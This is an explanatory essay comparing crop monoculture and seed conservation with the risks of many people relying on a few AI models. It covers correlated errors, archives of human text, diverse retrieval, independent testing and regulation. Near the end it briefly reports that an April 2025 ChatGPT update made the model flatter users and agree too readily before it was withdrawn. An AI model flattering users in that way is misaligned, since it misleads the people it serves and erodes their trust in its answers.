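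Public money could help preserve variety where customers won't pay for it. Hodel and West cite American tax exemptions for credit unions and government support for banks that serve minorities as precedents for preserving variety among institutions. The case for subsidies is weaker where monoculture does little harm. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets they model. Subsidies would be easier to justify for the mountain district's knowledge, which no company expects to sell.

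Rules can also spread the burden of maintaining diversity. Some maize contains a gene that kills insect pests, but widespread planting favours insects that can survive it. DiLeo (2010) explains that growers therefore plant rows of ordinary maize as a refuge where susceptible insects can live and breed. Growers lose some yield this way, but they all benefit if the gene keeps working, so US regulators and the seed company's contracts required the refuge. A health service could similarly require its hospitals to use diagnostic programs with different training data, so that a flaw in one program didn't affect every patient.

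Seed companies later made the rule easier to follow by mixing ordinary seed into the same bag, so growers no longer had to plant separate rows. A chatbot company could similarly check medical answers automatically against a model trained on different text and tell users when the answers differ. Users would not have to compare chatbots themselves, but the company would have to pay for the second model, and might not unless customers or regulators insisted.

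## Conserving seeds and conserving knowledge

Growers can mix varieties and breeders can cross them only if those varieties still exist. Farmers and scientists have worked for about a century to stop old varieties from disappearing, and their experience helps in judging plans to preserve minority knowledge. They still disagree about how much diversity has been lost.

### The 75% figure

The best-known estimate is that the world lost 75% of its crop diversity during the twentieth century. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published it in 1993. FAO called it an estimate in one paragraph, listed it as a fact in another, and gave no source in either. That December, the Los Angeles Times' *Dangers of Narrowing the Field* stated it as fact. In 2010, FAO's *Crop biodiversity* repeated it while announcing a report that did not attempt to measure the loss.

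The three-quarters figure seems to have begun as a prediction about Europe. Cary Fowler, who wrote the 1990 book *Shattering* with Pat Mooney, gave its history in a comment on the blog post *Building the SDGs on dodgy premises* (2017). Erna Bennett of FAO had told the two writers that Europe would eventually lose three-quarters of its varieties if new European rules took many of them off the market. As others repeated this, it turned into a claim that the world had already lost three-quarters of its genetic diversity. Fowler later worked at FAO and told the director-general's office that the figure was inaccurate, but FAO kept using it.

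In *100% sure that 75% is incorrect*, a post on a crop diversity blog, Luigi acknowledges that the true loss could still be 75%, but points out that nobody has done the necessary count across every crop in every country.

The figure's history is a small example of correlated error. Someone who checked it in a newspaper, a UN fact sheet and a charity's briefing would have found that all three agreed, because each repeated one person's forecast.

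Another popular claim, that 93% of American varieties are extinct, comes from comparing a 1903 list with the US government's seed collection in 1983. A variety could be missing from the collection and still grow in somebody's garden, though Fowler suspects that most of the missing ones are extinct.

### What researchers have measured

Genetic erosion is the loss of crop diversity in a given area over a given period. In *Crop genetic erosion*, Khoury (2021) reviewed 232 original studies that looked for changes in crop diversity over time.

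| Where researchers measured diversity | Studies | Found loss | Found stability | Found increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landraces on farms | 139 | 86% | 34% | 24% |
| Modern cultivars | 105 | 68% | 44% | 48% |
| Wild relatives of crops | 33 | 91% | 18% | 15% |
| Samples in seed banks | 28 | 86% | 43% | 29% |

The rows add up to more than 100% because one study can find both losses and gains. Overall, 79% of the studies found some loss. This is a share of studies, not of diversity, so it doesn't support the 75% figure. A study in which one variety out of 100 disappeared counts as much as one in which 90 did. Researchers may also prefer to work where they expect to find losses.

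The evidence on modern cultivars is the most mixed. Van de Wouw and colleagues combined 44 papers on eight field crops. Diversity among newly released cultivars fell by about 6% in the 1960s and later recovered, according to the summary of their work in *Breeding Has Increased the Diversity of Cultivated Tomato in The Netherlands*. In Dutch tomatoes, diversity has risen about nine-fold since the 1960s. Metakovsky, Melnik and colleagues (2024) report in *How Important Are Genetic Diversity and Cultivar Uniformity in Wheat?* that the diversity of wheat's storage proteins stayed high and stable throughout the twentieth century. FAO conceded in its second world report that some rigorous measurements "have not yielded the expected evidence of erosion".

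### Why the answers differ

These findings are easier to reconcile if diversity can fall at two stages. *Our shared global responsibility* describes the first, in which a few modern varieties, or even one, replace many landraces. After that, diversity among the modern varieties can rise or fall.

Suppose farmers in a valley give up 30 landraces in 1965 and plant five cultivars. In 1985 they replace those with five new cultivars that differ from one another just as much. A study of cultivars from 1965 to 1985 would find no loss, while a study of the valley from 1960 to 1985 would find a drop from 30 varieties to five. Both would be correct, but even the second would understate the loss, because each landrace also contained variation of its own.

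Van de Wouw and colleagues also studied the cultivars that breeders released, which may differ from those farmers planted. Breeders could release 50 varied cultivars in a decade while most farmers planted the same two.

The measured loss of diversity also depends on the size of the area. *On-farm diversity and production challenges in Ethiopian tef* asked farmers in four districts which landraces of tef, a cereal, they remembered from two or three decades earlier. They named 26, of which only ten were still in the fields, a loss of 62%. But no district had lost more than 29% of its landraces. The combined loss was much larger because most of the missing landraces had grown in only one district.

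Counting named varieties can overstate or understate genetic diversity. A reader commenting on *Building the SDGs on dodgy premises* quotes the geneticist Steve Tanksley's estimate that about ten mutant genes create all the visible variety of traditional tomatoes. Modern tomatoes may look more alike in a shop, but breeders have given them many genes from wild species.

Crops can also lose diversity for reasons other than the spread of modern cultivars. *Research highlights, The Plant Genome, Volume 16, Issue 4* describes a comparison of the Fabada beans that Spanish farmers grow now with seed that a regional collection had kept for 30 years. The current crop was less diverse, but modern cultivars could not explain the loss.

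Researchers who study AI models have a similar problem with baselines. Wright and colleagues found that newer models gave more varied answers than older ones, but this comparison, like one between successive cultivars, can't detect knowledge that was already missing from the oldest model. The Spanish researchers could measure a loss because somebody had stored the old seed. Researchers likewise need dated text from before ChatGPT to measure how people's writing has changed since.

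### Keeping seed outside the field

A seed bank, or gene bank, keeps samples of many varieties away from the fields where they grew. Staff dry the seed, seal it and usually keep it at about −18°C. Seed slowly dies even in the cold, so staff test from time to time whether a sample still germinates. When too few seeds do, they sow some of the sample and harvest fresh seed, a process called regeneration.

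The Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov built the first great seed collection in the 1920s and 1930s. According to *Exploring the nature of science through courage and purpose*, he recognised genetic erosion decades before most scientists and planned worldwide expeditions to collect plants. During the siege of Leningrad in the Second World War, several scientists at his institute starved to death rather than eat its seeds. The United States now divides its national collection among 27 sites, each responsible for particular crops. Together, the sites send out more than 250,000 samples a year.

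The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened inside an Arctic mountain in 2008, stores backup copies for other seed banks. Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026) reports that the vault holds more than 1.4 million samples from over 130 seed banks. In October 2026, 21 seed banks added more than 16,000 samples, including 773 from Ukraine. Zhang's *挪威斯瓦尔巴种子库新增逾1.6万份样本* (2026) reports that the vault has room for 4.5 million samples and that depositors still own their seed.

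The Syrian war tested this arrangement. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) had a seed bank near Aleppo with about 141,000 samples of wheat, barley, lentils and other crops. The last staff left in 2014. According to ICARDA, the seed was still in safe storage, but nobody could grow it to produce fresh seed or send it to breeders.

By then ICARDA had sent 116,476 samples to Svalbard, about 80% of the collection. It took back 38,073 of them in 2015, 54,354 in 2017 and the last 24,049 in 2019, and used them to set up new seed banks in Lebanon and Morocco. Staff there have regenerated more than 30,000 samples a year since 2016, according to the Crop Trust's *An international rescue mission from Syria to Svalbard*. They have also sent new copies back to the vault.

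The rescue worked because ICARDA had made copies before the war and had land and trained staff elsewhere. Frozen seed would have been of little use without people to grow it. About a fifth of the collection had no copy in Svalbard.

### Samples that die or that nobody can use

According to FAO's *The Third Report on the State of the World's Plant Genetic Resources* (2025), the world's seed banks hold about 5.9 million samples. By the end of 2022, 41% had a safety copy elsewhere, up from 15% in 2014. That leaves about 3.5 million without one, although many samples in different banks are near-duplicates. About 24% need regeneration, and roughly 30% have no known country of origin.

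Many seed banks lack money and staff. *Identifying gaps and challenges for conserving crop diversity in genebanks* reports that every national seed bank in its review fell short of quality standards and performance goals. Bananas and other crops without storable seed can't go to Svalbard, so curators must keep them as living plants or tissue in a laboratory.

Even a well-run seed bank can lose diversity when it grows new seed from a stored sample. Suppose 1% of the copies of some gene in a maize landrace are a variant that gives resistance to a disease. If staff grow 50 randomly chosen plants, each with two copies of the gene, there is a 37% chance of losing the variant. A model that learns from only 100 texts has the same chance of missing a claim found in 1% of texts. Growing 100 plants cuts the seed bank's risk to 13% but takes twice the land. Such losses, along with accidental mixing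 of samples, help explain why most of the seed-bank studies in Khoury's review found that diversity had declined.

Stored seed also stops adapting. A landrace that has been in a freezer since 1975 has had no contact with the diseases that have evolved since. Breeders can still use its genes, but a farmer who sowed it might get a poor harvest.

### The wild rice that stopped a virus

In the 1970s, grassy stunt virus damaged rice from India to Indonesia. Breeders tested samples of cultivated and wild rice for resistance, more than 17,000 of them in four years according to FAO. Other accounts give a lower number, but also report only one useful source, a population of the wild species *Oryza nivara* from near Gonda, in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. The International Rice Research Institute had seed from it in its collection.

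A single gene provided the resistance, so breeders could transfer it by repeatedly crossing the wild plant with cultivated rice and keeping the resistant offspring. By the early 1990s, farmers were growing rice with this gene on 110,000 square kilometres, an area about the size of Bulgaria.

The collectors could not have known that the plant would matter. A weedy wild rice has little value as food, and nobody could have recorded its resistance to a disease before testing it. A much smaller collection would probably have missed the gene. If only one of 17,000 samples had it, a random 1,000 of them would have had a 6% chance of including that sample.

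Breeders could also test seedlings quickly and reliably by exposing them to the virus and seeing which stayed healthy. Without such a test, they could not have told the useful sample from the other 17,000. The gene protected rice against only one strain of the virus, so breeders still needed a varied collection after finding it.

### Varieties that stay on the farm

On-farm conservation means that farmers keep growing old varieties and saving their seed. The plants continue to adapt to new diseases and weather, and people keep learning how to grow and cook them. According to FAO's 2025 report, farmers in 51 countries grow landraces and other farmers' varieties on about 35 million hectares. In 21 countries, farmers can borrow or exchange seed at more than 600 community seed banks. FAO's surveys found that an average of 6% of the diversity of such varieties was under threat, but the figure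 was at least 18% in half of the world's regions. The surveys cover only some places, and threatened varieties haven't yet disappeared.

This strategy is vulnerable because it depends on particular people. *Monitoring Genetic Erosion of Aromatic and Medicinal Plant Species in Alentejo* describes a 2011 follow-up with growers in southern Portugal who had taken part in a 2002–03 survey of coriander and two kinds of mint. It estimated the risk of loss for cultivated plants at about a third. The grower's death accounted for 67% of losses. The local custom of giving seeds and cuttings to neighbours seemed to delay losses.

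Sharing can help a great deal. If each household has a one-in-three chance of losing a variety over such a period, and households lose it independently, the chance that it disappears altogether is 33% with one household, 4% with three and 0.4% with five. But the losses aren't independent if all the households' children move to the city, or if a new mill refuses to buy the grain. Similarly, five families might each keep using the mountain method of storing grain for their own reasons, but the method could still disappear if all their children ask the same chatbot how to store grain.

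Farmers who keep a low-yielding variety for the world's benefit give up income. Aid can make it harder to keep such varieties. FAO reports that after droughts, floods and wars, most projects that gave farmers seed aimed to restore production and distributed only a few varieties of a few crops.

The two strategies work best together. In Peru's Potato Park, Quechua communities grow hundreds of native potatoes. In 2004 the International Potato Center, which has a large collection in Lima, agreed to return varieties that had disappeared from local fields. The communities later sent their own seed to Svalbard. The collection protected the potatoes against local loss, while the farmers contributed their knowledge and grew the potatoes in changing conditions, neither of which frozen storage can provide.

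### Archives of human writing

A text archive resembles a seed bank because it preserves what people wrote even when nobody is using it. The largest is the Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, which had saved a trillion web pages by October 2025. Each copy has a date, so readers can check what a page looked like before chatbots existed. In 2025, Harvard University released scans of nearly a million old books in more than 250 languages for training AI.

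Some people now collect text because it predates generative AI. In 2023 the programmer John Graham-Cumming started a website that lists such collections, including a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022. He named the site after low-background steel, which factories made before the first nuclear explosions. Physicists value this steel for sensitive instruments because it has less radioactive contamination. One of the collections is wordfreq, which recorded how often people used words in more than 40 languages. Its maintainer, Robyn Speer, stopped updating it in 2024 because so much text on the web no longer came from people.

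These archives could give developers the fresh human text that slowed the loss of rare words in Le's experiments. But an early date doesn't guarantee that a person wrote the text. Spam and machine translation were common long before ChatGPT, and machine translation could make up much of the web text in a language with few speakers. An archive that stops in 2022 also lacks everything people have learned since. Archivists therefore need to keep adding new work and recording who wrote it and how, as seed banks keep sending new samples to Svalbard.

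Old texts can be decisive, as the wild rice was. In 1969 the Chinese government asked the pharmaceutical chemist Tu Youyou to look for a malaria drug in traditional medicine. Tu's team collected about 2,000 recipes and tested some 380 extracts from about 200 herbs. Sweet wormwood looked promising, but the results were inconsistent. Tu then noticed that the physician Ge Hong, in a fourth-century handbook, had instructed readers to soak the plant in water and wring out the juice, without boiling it. Tu tried a lower temperature, and the new extract worked. It led to artemisinin, the basis of today's standard malaria treatments.

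The handbook survived because people had copied it for 1,600 years, but researchers needed laboratory tests to find out which of the old recipes worked. Many traditional remedies involve boiling the herb, so a summary that gave only the typical method would have left out the unusual detail that Tu needed.

Archives share other weaknesses with seed banks. A recording that isn't labeled with its date, place or language is like one of the seed samples of unknown origin. Copies kept in one place are vulnerable, as an attack showed when it took the Internet Archive offline in October 2024. AI has also made some website owners less willing to let others preserve their pages. In August 2025, Reddit began blocking the Internet Archive from saving most of its site because, it said, AI companies had been taking Reddit's posts from the archive.

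However, AI can make neglected archives more useful. Models can transcribe handwriting, translate it and suggest catalogue entries, which might take a small museum decades. In 2023, researchers used machine learning to read more than 2,000 characters inside a charred scroll from Herculaneum, a Roman town that Vesuvius buried in 79 CE. Unrolling the scroll would have destroyed it. Better AI can recover knowledge that seemed lost when, as in this case, the physical record still exists.

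### Knowledge that people keep using

An archive can't preserve everything about a practice. FAO calls the documentation of traditional knowledge about crops "a major gap", so a seed bank may have a bean but no record of how to cook it safely. Skills such as judging by touch whether grain is dry have to pass from person to person, so conserving knowledge also requires people to keep using it, much as on-farm conservation requires farmers to keep growing a crop.

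Māori communities in New Zealand have done this for their language. In 1982 they opened the first *kōhanga reo*, or language nests, where fluent older people look after small children in Māori. The children learn the language by using it, and they can make up new words for new things, as a crop that farmers still grow adapts to new conditions. Dictionaries and recordings support this work but couldn't replace it.

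Some communities also record their own language for use in AI. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, asked speakers to read sentences aloud and collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build a program that turns spoken Māori into text. Its licence for the data is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and permits only projects that benefit Māori.

This costs more than saving web pages, because people have to give their time year after year. It also faces the same danger as the Portuguese herbs, since many of the most fluent speakers are old. Where money is short, interviews with the last people who know a practice should usually come before another copy of a popular website, which will probably still be online in five years.

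### Who controls access and who benefits

Seed collecting has led to disputes over ownership. In 1993, FAO described how scientists from rich countries had freely collected seed in Asia, Africa and Latin America, while breeders could claim exclusive rights over the varieties they developed from it. Governments of poorer countries asked why the farmers who had looked after the original plants received nothing. A 2001 treaty gave breeders easier access to many major crops and required some commercial users to pay into a common fund.

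Communities that provide language data have similar objections. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model whose training data included more than 1,300 hours of audio labelled as Māori. Te Hiku's staff asked where the audio had come from and who had given permission to use it. They feared that outside companies would sell the language back to its speakers.

African researchers have tried to copy the idea behind the seed treaty. Their Nwulite Obodo licence lets people in developing countries use language data freely, but asks users from richer countries to agree on some benefit in return. Mozilla's Common Voice project has mostly taken the opposite approach, offering recordings in more than 100 languages free to anyone.

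Open data is more likely to reach the chatbots that people already use. If the mountain district puts its storage method online without restrictions, any developer can train on it, but the district may get no payment and no say in how chatbots describe the method. If it restricts access, it keeps control, but a young farmer who asks an ordinary chatbot may still hear only about the textbook method. A community could publish the storage method and keep sacred stories or the locations of rare plants private. The speakers are better placed than a developer to decide what to publish.

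### Getting stored knowledge into answers

Even a perfectly preserved booklet is useless to someone who doesn't know it exists. With retrieval, a chatbot could find the booklet in an archive and use it to answer that person's question, and developers wouldn't have to train a new model each time the archive grew. In tests by Wright and colleagues, retrieval from the web made models' answers more varied.

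But retrieval usually favours the closest matches. Suppose 1,000 documents fit the question "How should I store grain?" equally well, only one of them describes the mountain method, and the chatbot retrieves ten at random. The chance that it retrieves the right one is 1%. If the chatbot has the user's location and searches the 20 documents from that district first, the chance rises to 50%. It may also need to search in the local language, even if the question is in English.

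A search program can also choose documents that differ from one another. One method, which computer scientists proposed in 1998, picks documents one at a time by this score:

**score = a × relevance − (1 − a) × similarity to the closest document already chosen**

Here a is a number between 0 and 1, and a lower value favours variety. Suppose the program has already chosen one textbook page. A second textbook page has a relevance of 0.89 and a similarity of 0.95 to the first. The museum's booklet has a relevance of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.50 to the first page.

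| Value of a | Score of the second textbook page | Score of the booklet | Next choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.706 | 0.625 | Textbook page |
| 0.7 | 0.338 | 0.375 | Booklet |

The formula doesn't measure whether an unusual document is correct. A page of invented advice would also differ from the textbook and could score just as well. Retrieval therefore needs collections that somebody has checked, such as museum records or interviews reviewed by local farmers. Retrieving pages from the open web would do little good if chatbots had written most of them.

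Even then, the model can read the booklet and leave it out of its answer, because its training favours one confident answer. Developers would have to check whether rare methods appear in the final answers as well as in the search results. They could also make the chatbot name and link to its source. A young farmer who learns that the method comes from the district museum can go there, ask who still stores grain that way, and learn from those people how to tell by touch when the grain is dry.

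## Finding shared weaknesses and replacing what fails

American maize growers kept planting uniform fields after the 1970 blight. Seed companies replaced the component that had failed, and breeders came to rely on spotting new diseases early and having other varieties ready. This approach is easier for farmers than mixing varieties, because they can keep growing whatever pays best. But it works only if somebody knows which crops share a weakness, notices when a disease begins to spread through them, and can supply a replacement in time.

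### Getting rid of the Texas cytoplasm

The remedy was to return to seed with normal cytoplasm, which meant workers had to pull off tassels by hand again. Doyle (2001), in *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President*, a reposted chapter from a 1985 book critical of the seed industry, writes that companies grew extra seed over the winter in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina, but by spring had enough new seed for only about 23% of the crop. AgWeb's estimate, which includes partly resistant seed, is about half a crop.

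Companies sent much of the resistant seed to the South, hoping to keep the blight from spreading north. Many Midwestern farmers got blends of resistant and susceptible seed. Farmers in northern and western states, where cool or dry weather had held back the disease in 1970, got susceptible seed.

The blight did little damage in 1971, but observers disagreed about why. Growers had planted more resistant seed than expected, but Bauer, drawing on fortnightly field observations across the Corn Belt in *The Corn Blight Problem*, attributed the low damage mainly to a warm spring, which allowed early planting, and a cool, dry spell from mid-July. Poneleit and Evans (1971), in *Kentucky Hybrid Corn Performance Test*, attributed it mainly to resistant seed, since the fungus still severely damaged Kentucky maize with Texas cytoplasm. Both could be right, because resistance matters more where the weather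 suits the disease. The mild year is therefore weak evidence that the industry could have coped with a second bad summer.

Resistant seed was plentiful by planting time in 1972, nearly two years after the epidemic. Even that speed required shortcuts, and according to AgWeb, new hybrids reached farmers in 1971 without the usual long testing. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* credits public research with ending the crisis.

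Seed companies soon wanted to stop detasselling again. Gracen and Grogan (1974), in *Diversity and Suitability for Hybrid Production of Different Sources*, report that companies were already introducing other male-sterile cytoplasms, which resisted race T. If every company had chosen the same one, maize could have acquired a new shared weakness. Not every country acted on the American experience. South African breeders withdrew the Texas cytoplasm only after their own outbreak in 1974, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management of maize*.

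### A warning that tests failed to confirm

American breeders had missed an earlier chance to act. Doyle describes reports from two Philippine breeders, published in 1962 and 1965, that the blight was badly damaging maize with Texas cytoplasm. Art Hooker, who would identify the danger in 1970, tested the same lines in Illinois in 1963, but he found no difference between the Texas and normal cytoplasms and didn't publish the result. Donald Duvick, a breeder at the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, suggested that growing conditions in the Philippines had weakened the plants.

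Hooker's test was sensible, but it gave false reassurance because it didn't use race T. Growing more American hybrids in the Philippines, where the new race was present, might have shown how many were at risk.

### What changed after 1972

The US National Academy of Sciences appointed a committee to find out whether other crops were in similar danger. Its report, *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972), called most of them "impressively uniform genetically and impressively vulnerable", in a passage Doyle quotes. It attributed this to economic and legal pressures, such as food companies' preference for one kind of crop. The committee recommended planting more varieties widely, breeding from more diverse material and collecting more of the world's disappearing seed.

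Duvick, in *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve*, checked how much had changed a decade later.

| Crop | Share planted to the six leading varieties, 1970 | Share in 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotton | 68% | 38% |
| Soybeans | 56% | 42% |
| Maize (hybrids from the six leading inbred lines) | 71% | 43% |
| Wheat | 41% | 38% (1979) |

Farmers had spread their planting over more varieties, but those varieties could still be closely related. The National Research Council cites a comparison of maize hybrids from 1981 and 1986 that found no change in genetic diversity.

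Duvick argued that farmers also had protection that didn't show in the fields. The breeders who answered Duvick's 1981 survey had 7,642 maize varieties in advanced trials. When a new virus attacked southern maize, breeders quickly found resistance in productive lines with some Cuban ancestry. Leading varieties also stayed in use for only seven to nine years on average, so a disease had limited time to adapt to each. Duvick worked for a company that sold such varieties, but how quickly breeders found virus resistance supports the argument.

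Pinto beans fared worse, even though a scientist who co-wrote the 1972 report had predicted the danger in 1977. The scientist used the similarity of bean varieties and the area each covered to calculate that pinto beans faced the highest risk. In 1981 and 1982, rust cut yields by 25–50% in Colorado and Wyoming, the most exposed states. Most farmers had kept planting susceptible varieties, and the main effort to breed resistant ones came after the epidemic.

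The government also let its inventory of crops go out of date. GAO's *The Department of Agriculture Can Minimize the Risk of Potential Crop Failures* (1981), a report by the federal audit office, found that the department still hadn't fully assessed how vulnerable the nation's crops were or updated the 1969 figures on varieties. The department blamed a lack of resources. By 1993, according to the National Research Council, it no longer tracked which varieties farmers planted.

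### Watching wheat for stem rust

Wheat scientists have kept a more ambitious watch for new strains of disease. In the late 1990s, researchers in Uganda found a strain of stem rust, now called Ug99, that could infect wheat with the resistance gene Sr31. Breeders had taken this gene from rye and put it into wheat varieties around the world, so these varieties shared a hidden weakness, as the maize hybrids had. In 2005 Norman Borlaug, who had bred many of the Green Revolution's wheats, helped start an international campaign against the strain.

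Breeders now send their wheat to Kenya, where Ug99 is established, and researchers there expose it to the fungus in the field. A breeder in India can find a weakness before the strain arrives there. Other scientists collect infected plants, identify the strains and work out where the wind may carry the spores.

Ug99 and its descendants have spread through much of eastern and southern Africa and reached Yemen and Iran, but they haven't caused the worldwide losses that some scientists feared. Several countries released resistant varieties before the strain reached them. That is encouraging, though nobody knows how much damage Ug99 would have done without the campaign.

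Many farmers in Ethiopia switched to a wheat called Digalu, which resisted Ug99, the strain of stem rust that everyone was watching. Digalu became a new monoculture, and in late 2013 a different strain of stem rust attacked it, destroying almost the entire crop in some fields.

Breeders try to avoid this by combining several resistance genes in one plant. If one spore in a million can overcome the first gene and one in a million can overcome the second, only one in a trillion can overcome both, provided the two abilities arise independently. The National Research Council reports that some combinations have protected wheat longer than single genes did.

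### An inventory and regular tests for AI

A similar strategy for AI would let people keep using a few popular chatbots while companies and independent testers looked for shared faults. The first step would be to disclose an inventory for each model, listing any base model the developer adapted, the main sources of training text, other models that wrote some of that text, and the search engine the model uses. A hospital that buys two diagnostic programs to get a second opinion could then check whether both use the same base model.

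Disclosing what went into a crop or a model isn't enough to identify which part is dangerous. Seed companies knew in 1969 that their hybrids shared the Texas cytoplasm, but most didn't know that this mattered. Similarly, a list of a million training websites doesn't show which page led several models to make the same mistake.

Independent testers would therefore need to give leading models the same questions several times a year and publish how often their mistakes coincide. They should keep the questions secret, so that developers can't train on them, and ask some people the same questions for comparison. They should regularly add questions that have recently caused failures, as the Kenyan researchers use strains that are now spreading, because an old set of questions could give the same false reassurance as the 1963 test in Illinois.

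Incident reports could supply new test questions. If a pharmacist reports that a chatbot gave the wrong dose of a medicine, testers could ask every other leading model the same question that day. Hospitals and other important users would also need a fallback, such as an earlier version of the model, a contract with another supplier, or staff who can still do the work without AI.

### What regulators and companies require

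The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models require part of this inventory. Since August 2025, developers have had to publish a summary of the training data for each new model, and they have until August 2027 to do so for models released before then. The official template requires them to name any general-purpose model they adapted or used to generate training data. Large companies must also list the top 10% of websites they collected text from, ranked by amount of content.

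Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. But the rules treat each model separately and don't require anyone to test whether different companies' models make the same mistakes. A code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed names four risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must consider other risks too, but the four don't include shared factual errors or the loss of minority knowledge. A wrong boiling point would count as a serious incident only if it led to serious harm.

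Warnings from the Bank of England and the ESRB show that financial regulators are more directly concerned about many firms making the same mistake. Regulators are still working out how to monitor this risk. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the main economies, proposed ways to measure firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers, but found that most authorities were only starting to collect the data.

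EU law has required financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers since January 2025. That November, supervisors named 19 suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Such a register can show that 100 banks depend on one company, but not that two companies' models learned from the same text. In January 2026 a committee of British MPs urged regulators to run stress tests specifically for AI. Regulators could use such a test to examine what would happen if several lenders' models misjudged the same loans, but none of these measures requires anyone to compare models' errors.

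AI companies' published principles deal mostly with how their own models behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, acknowledges that copies of one model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes add up. It also warns against flattening the world's diversity. OpenAI's Model Spec says its models should present different perspectives fairly and avoid steering users towards an opinion. Neither document commits the company to testing whether its models share mistakes with a rival's. The two companies did test each other's models in 2025, including for invented facts. They published how often each model failed, but not how often models from both companies failed on the same question.

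### Fast repairs and fast failures

A company can correct a model far faster than growers could replace the Texas cytoplasm, but a faulty correction can reach all the model's users just as fast. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. The update made the software try to read a 21st input when it had received only 20, and the computers crashed.

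CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, by which time it had crashed about 8.5 million computers. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so they couldn't download the correction and technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Restoring nearly all the machines took about ten days.

CrowdStrike had checked the update, but the checking program was also faulty. Software updates can spread much faster than a bad batch of maize seed, which could never have reached every field in one morning. The company now releases such updates in stages. If it had first sent this one to 1% of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

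Chatbot companies can also release updates in stages, but a change in a model's answers is harder to spot than a crash. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. Some testers had felt something was slightly off, but the company went ahead because other results looked good. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the release.

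Quick repairs help little if nobody notices the fault. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 people a day the same wrong answer, and its developer needs one day to fix the error after somebody reports it. If the report comes after one day, 20,000 people get the wrong answer, compared with about 3.7 million if it comes after a year.

### Losses that raise no alarm

Users may never report an omission. A young farmer who asks how to store grain and gets a good textbook answer has nothing to complain about, even if every leading chatbot has stopped mentioning the mountain method. Releasing the update in stages wouldn't help, because the first 1% of users would be as unaware of the omission as everyone else. Testers could read 10,000 accurate answers about storing grain without noticing it. They would have to know about the method already and check for it by name, so somebody must first record it.

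Monitoring for failures also misses harm from advice that works fairly well. The firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model and the growers who settle on the worse vine treatment do worse than they could, but they have no failure to report.
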